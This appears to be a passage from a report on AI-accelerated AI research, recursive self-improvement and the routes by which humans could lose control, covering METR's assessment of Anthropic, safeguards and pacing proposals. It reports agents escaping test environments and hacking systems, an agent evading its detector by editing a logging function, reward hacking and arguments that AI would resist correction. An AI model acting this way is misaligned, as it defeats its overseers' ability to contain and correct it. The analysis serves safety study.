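Anthropic could redact any private information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to estimate $k$ and $b$. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this finding without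 the redacted evidence.

The assessment also found that AI working alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this could change soon. For now, the measured acceleration comes from people working with AI. The growth model assumes that AI does all the research, which is still some way off.

The exact multiple matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of research from before AI contributed much to it, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the increase. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.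 The 0.03 gap between that figure and two is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

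If total progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimates the difference in three steps.

Progress comes from training with more computing power and from using that power more efficiently. If only efficiency gains have sped up, their pace must have more than doubled for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that it rose 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Research needs labour and experiments in roughly equal measure, so with no extra computing power, labour must have risen by the square of that increase, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Anthropic needs still more labour to keep up the new pace, and Cotra's final estimate is an increase of about 10 times.

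Cotra compares the tenfold increase to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day. Having ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way and duplicate work. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched the effect by hiring any number of people. The figure is close to the 12-fold increase that Anthropic staff informally report, though, for the reasons METR has given, such reports are weak evidence.

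The estimate is very sensitive to the starting figure. If efficiency and computing power contributed equally to past progress, doubling the total rate of progress requires efficiency to improve 3 times as fast and labour to rise 9-fold. If the total rate has instead risen only 1.4-fold, as in METR's comparison across all developers, efficiency must improve 1.8 times as fast and labour must rise about 3-fold. These estimates do not yet allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

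Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's comparison doesn't establish compounding, because it covers the average pace in two periods, and a single change from one pace to another fits both columns of the growth table. Showing that $k$ exceeds $b$ would require the acceleration to continue through several generations of models and to be separated from any growth in computing power. On the other hand, Cotra's last step shows that even a steady doubled pace is hard to sustain. Human staff numbers grow at about the old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to prevent progress from slowing.

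### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish research work without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on 18 November, covers the company's use of agents, its researchers' time and the resulting experiments and code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

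| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied greatly by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Under Amdahl's law, the weakest areas will increasingly limit the overall speed of progress. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, raised the same concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Tasks that resist automation could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and so could limits on computing power.

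These estimates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. They understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and choose those. Success rates and task lengths also don't measure how much a task contributed to the next model. A four-hour task that an agent finished may be one that nobody would have bothered with before.

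According to the September report, OpenAI's research organisation also recorded 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean 3.1 times as much scientific output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power by then, so it's hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

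People remain heavily involved. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The agents are also expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day. The agents use the same computers that experiments need, which is another reason to doubt that more AI labour leads directly to faster progress.

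### Forecasts

METR's assessment surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Benjamin Todd projects from Anthropic's internal data on automation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the last steps will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which Amdahl's law gives good reason to question.

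The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so their forecasts share most of its uncertainty.

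A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Panelists predicted when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) said 2047.

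Timing may explain some of the gap, because the panel answered in April and May, about six months before METR published its assessment. Different definitions don't explain it, because beating top experts at virtually every task is at least as demanding as the panel's milestone.

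## How self-modification could end in loss of human control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. No self-modifying system has caused it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents it produced, though they added that scaled-up versions of their work could be unsafe. The argument that self-modification could end this way has four premises:

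1. The system changes faster than people can review the changes.
2. Tests stop predicting how the system will behave.
3. Errors in its goals pass to later versions.
4. A later version gains the means to resist correction.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that support for one step of such a pathway doesn't automatically extend to the others. Some premises may also hold when improvement is slow, or in ordinary AI development without recursive self-improvement. If so, preventing self-modification would remove only part of the danger.

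### When changes outpace review

In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's software. According to Anthropic, the engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. If checking a fix properly takes a tenth as long as writing it, one person would need nearly five months to check them all. Few companies would wait that long, and Anthropic already relies partly on its automated reviewer. The experimental Darwin Gödel Machine goes further, testing and storing its own rewrites without human approval. Hyperagents warns that systems that rewrite themselves could change far faster than people can audit them.

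Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that a closed loop, with no outside input, could keep improving. Much of recent models' progress in coding and mathematics came from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, but no program can check a choice of what to research. Salvaggio cites a study that gave agents the research questions from unpublished conference papers and had the human researchers grade the results. The agents could build experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had plainly failed. Copies of one model also tend to make similar choices, so a closed loop may just repeat itself.

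This is a good objection to the idea of a system that improves itself with nobody involved, but it is weaker evidence that human review will keep up. People at Anthropic still choose the direction of research, and review has become a bottleneck anyway. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but argues that it doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. Review can fail without a fast takeoff, because it fails whenever models write more than people can read, and ordinary coding agents can already do that. A company could always hold changes back until someone had read them, but this would put it at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't wait.

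### When tests stop predicting behaviour

A test result applies only to the version that was tested. If an agent rewrites itself every day, a seven-week safety evaluation will be 49 versions out of date when it ends. Ordinary models change less often, but they also become too capable for existing tests to measure well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Reward hacking makes the results even less reliable.

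Evaluators can respond by writing harder tests and by recording how a model behaves in use. These records cover situations that nobody thought to test, but most become available only after release, and companies can use a new model in their own research before then. Slow improvement would help a lot because it would give evaluators time to do both.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic ran into this problem in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. Models had reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools,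 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's faults. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50 per cent. Employees who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 45 per cent would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low. The survey also began by telling employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

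Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR argued that if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously and bring the same dangers as full automation. Anthropic now describes a similar division of labor in its own work.

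METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer in its public report, so it prepared a second version of the review. In that version, METR dropped the complaint about the count but still found the evidence inadequate. METR's own confidence came from other evidence, mainly its tests of the model and months of public use with no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

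In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE reports that the company also became less sure that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress.

### When errors pass to successors

A fault in a system's goals is harder to remove than an ordinary bug if the faulty system helps build and check its replacement. Safeguards can also weaken unintentionally, as happened when a coding agent used strategies learned from its own work. Conitzer cites another recent finding that reasoning models can use their reasoning to bypass their safety training after further training on harmless material.

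Anthropic describes a future in which the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Whether that would happen depends on how many faults each generation adds and how many its auditors remove. Suppose each inherited fault leads to $g$ faults in the next generation, audits remove a share $d$ of these, and $\nu$ new faults escape notice each time. The number of faults $F$ then follows

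$$F_{n+1} = g(1-d)F_n + \nu$$

If $g(1-d)$ is below 1, the number of faults settles at a fixed level. With $g = 1.5$, $\nu = 1$ and audits that catch half of the inherited faults, it settles at 4. If the audits catch only a fifth, a system that started with no faults has about 26 after ten generations, and the number keeps growing. Real faults aren't this easy to count, and nobody has measured $g$ or $d$ for a system's goals.

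Better AI might also improve the audits. Anthropic says that well-aligned models could discover alignment methods that people have missed, or halt development if they judged it unsafe. Conitzer thinks running automated alignment research alongside self-improvement would be better than nothing, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

The equation doesn't include time, so ten generations could build up as many faults over ten years as over ten months. The slower pace would help only if people used the extra time to find more of them. The system doesn't have to rewrite itself for this to happen. If a company trains each model partly on the previous model's output, the same faults can pass from one model to the next even if people run every step.

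### When a system can resist correction

Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to resist correction that might change that goal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* predicts that self-improving models could put their own survival first and copy themselves to computers around the world.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that year that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents are the best evidence that agents can get past barriers meant to contain them, but nothing reported suggests that the agents had modified themselves. Conitzer treats the incidents as evidence of a now undeniable cybersecurity risk, and says the evidence for recursive self-improvement is less direct. He also notes that people disagree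 about how to divide responsibility between the AI and the people who gave it instructions and access.

An agent that can break out of a test environment doesn't necessarily tend to resist its developers. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that continued operation or extra resources may help a system reach its goal, but whether it seeks them depends on the system and its constraints. Staying out would also be harder than breaking out, because a system beyond its developers' reach would need computers to run on and a way to keep other people from switching them off. Anthropic doubts that recursive improvement would immediately change how factories and institutions work, and similar physical limits would slow an escaped system too.

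Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions whether a capable system would choose to improve itself, since its incentives are more complicated than the classic arguments assume. A system that can't be sure its successor will share its goals has the same reason for caution as its human developers. But this caution protects people only if the system decides whether to improve itself. An improvement loop that developers set up will keep rewriting an agent regardless of its incentives.

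In the 2026 version of the paper, Salib says that the argument should lower estimates of existential risk but doesn't count against careful regulation. AI that has never improved itself might still hack, deceive people for its own ends or control weapons, so active resistance doesn't require recursive self-improvement. But self-improvement could make resistance more dangerous by shortening the time between a model that can escape for an hour and one that can survive outside.

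### Losing control without a fight

A system that actively resisted control would probably leave evidence, such as a failed shutdown command or a copy of the model on somebody else's server. People could also lose control gradually by approving changes they no longer understand, because they would not know when to use their commands even if every command still worked.

Conitzer describes a process in which AI does nearly all the work and people only approve each step. After a while the people have trouble following the process, but they let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to simple programs in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman system that recommends an even more capable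 one.

Some of this may already be happening on a small scale. One Anthropic employee, describing the days when everything breaks, wrote, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One remark is weak evidence, and a confused engineer can still stop the work and investigate. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegating decisions to AI isn't a loss of control as long as people keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. They consider the loss permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control.

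How well people could keep up with a self-improving AI depends on how powerful it becomes, and Conitzer outlines three levels. The mildest is a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mostly through computers. A more powerful system would act directly in the physical world, perhaps building factories and robots, but people could still follow its reasoning. At the highest level, the AI would understand the world through concepts that people can't grasp. Even if it wanted people's opinions, asking them would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone could show which level is likely, and regards this as a reason not to begin self-improvement.

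Humans could lose control gradually as AI systems improve at an ordinary pace, if organisations hand over more decisions each year and lose the staff who could take them back. This would not require recursive self-improvement or a system that seeks power. Slow change leaves more chances to notice the problem, but it may happen without any single step looking alarming.

### Safeguards and their assumptions

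The most basic safeguard is to run a system in a closed environment, or sandbox. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had limited network access and a time limit on every run, and Hyperagents ran in containers with no general access to outside networks. Sandboxing assumes that the system can't find a weakness in the sandbox, and the incidents of 2026 show that this assumption can be false. It also assumes that the system can do its job inside the sandbox, which is true for a coding benchmark but not for an agent that works on a company's own code and computing clusters. The Hyperagents paper predicts that such safeguards will come under strain, and may become unworkable, as self-improving systems grow more capable.

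Both projects also record every code change and its test results, so researchers can trace a fault to the edit that caused it and go back to an earlier version. Rollback works only if somebody notices the fault and a sound earlier version exists. If refusals weaken gradually, there is no single bad edit to reverse. Restoring old code also doesn't recover stolen data or stop a copy of the agent running elsewhere.

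Human approval works only if the reviewer understands the change, has time to read it and is willing to refuse it. The volume of code makes all of this difficult, so a company might require human approval only for changes to the evaluator, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. But the system could still affect these indirectly through edits that look routine. For example, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got past its detector by editing a logging function.

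A more reliable approach is to put the most important code where the system can't edit it. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests including an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. The Hyperagents paper locks the scoring and the selection rule in its main experiments, which it says improves safety but limits self-modification.

They also measured the effect of unlocking the selection rule. Programs that started with random selection and could rewrite the rule averaged 0.491 on the test, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with a fixed rule designed by people. The differences weren't statistically significant, so locking the rule didn't measurably lower scores, though it might in a long run with a more capable system. Locking also protects only the parts that the designers thought to lock.

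Independent held-out tests can catch faults that the system's own evaluator misses. Hyperagents kept its final test tasks away from the agents, but notes that this doesn't stop them from gaming the score used during the search. The safeguard works only if the final tests don't share the evaluator's faults and the system behaves in use as it does under test. The testers must also be free to publish bad results. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review in May, although it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR describes only a right to redact non-public information.

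Several safeguards together are much stronger than one, but only if they fail independently. Suppose each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. All five will then fail in one case in 100,000. But a system that breaks out of its sandbox might also be able to alter the version records and the locked code. If one escape defeats all three, the chance that every safeguard fails rises to one in 1,000. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the records and the protected code on separate machines that the system cannot reach.

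### Why developers might go ahead anyway

Conitzer uses a simple game to examine why developers might start recursive self-improvement even if they thought it dangerous. Two developers each decide whether to start. A developer who starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of $r$ to both. The outcome depends on the size of $r$ and on whether a second attempt adds to the danger.

| Expected damage | Two attempts do twice the damage | Two attempts are no worse than one |
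|---|---|---|
| $r$ below 0.5 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| $r$ from 0.5 to 1 | Both start, though both would be better off if neither did | Both start, and both gain |
| $r$ above 1 | Neither starts | Both start or neither does |

The middle case on the left is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each developer does better by starting, whatever the other does, so an agreement to hold back would need enforcement. The last case on the right applies if self-improvement is either disastrous for everyone or safe for everyone, and nobody knows which. A developer who is sure that the other will hold back prefers to hold back too. But if the other is going ahead anyway, the danger already exists, and starting at least brings the benefit. In this case, each developer mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back.

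Conitzer compares AI companies to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well too, but both would prefer that neither did. He suspects that the companies are heading for the worse outcome out of habit, because pushing ahead was reasonable when the risks were small.

It is hard to verify that AI developers have paused. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argues that stopping alone would mostly change which company is in front.

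### Proposals for slowing down

Even people who want conditions on self-improvement disagree about what those conditions should be. At an October 2026 event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead. The members filled a spreadsheet with suggestions ranging from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI. Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so widely because the members were imagining different outcomes.

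Public proposals in 2026 focused on gaining time. On 28 July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading AI companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on their premises. They would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

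A wait of this kind gives people time to review and test a model before it affects its successor. METR's review of the February risk report took 52 days from its official start to the finished drafts, and its later assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. The proposed 60 to 90 days would allow for reviews of about that length, but 14 days would be too short. Neither wait would help with a fault that the tests can't detect.

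David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by making it harder for others to compete. The suspicion is reasonable, because an established company can more easily afford assessments and resident evaluators than a new one. But the plan would also delay Anthropic's own models, and a rule that benefits the company that proposed it can still reduce the risk.

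Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. One likely reason for the small effect is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

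OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on capability instead of fixed waits, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Companies would agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

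$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word of an $N$-word text. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Perplexity misses even more of what makes self-modifying agents capable. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came entirely from its scaffold, so the base model's perplexity didn't change.

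Any such rule also has to define what it covers. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Telling the two apart is difficult because the same agents may do both.

### What EU law covers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August report on the new powers. These powers apply whether or not a model helps to improve itself.

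The incidents in which agents left their test environments may become an early test of the law. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could act once a company puts a model on the market, but might have no power over internal experiments in which earlier models helped build it.
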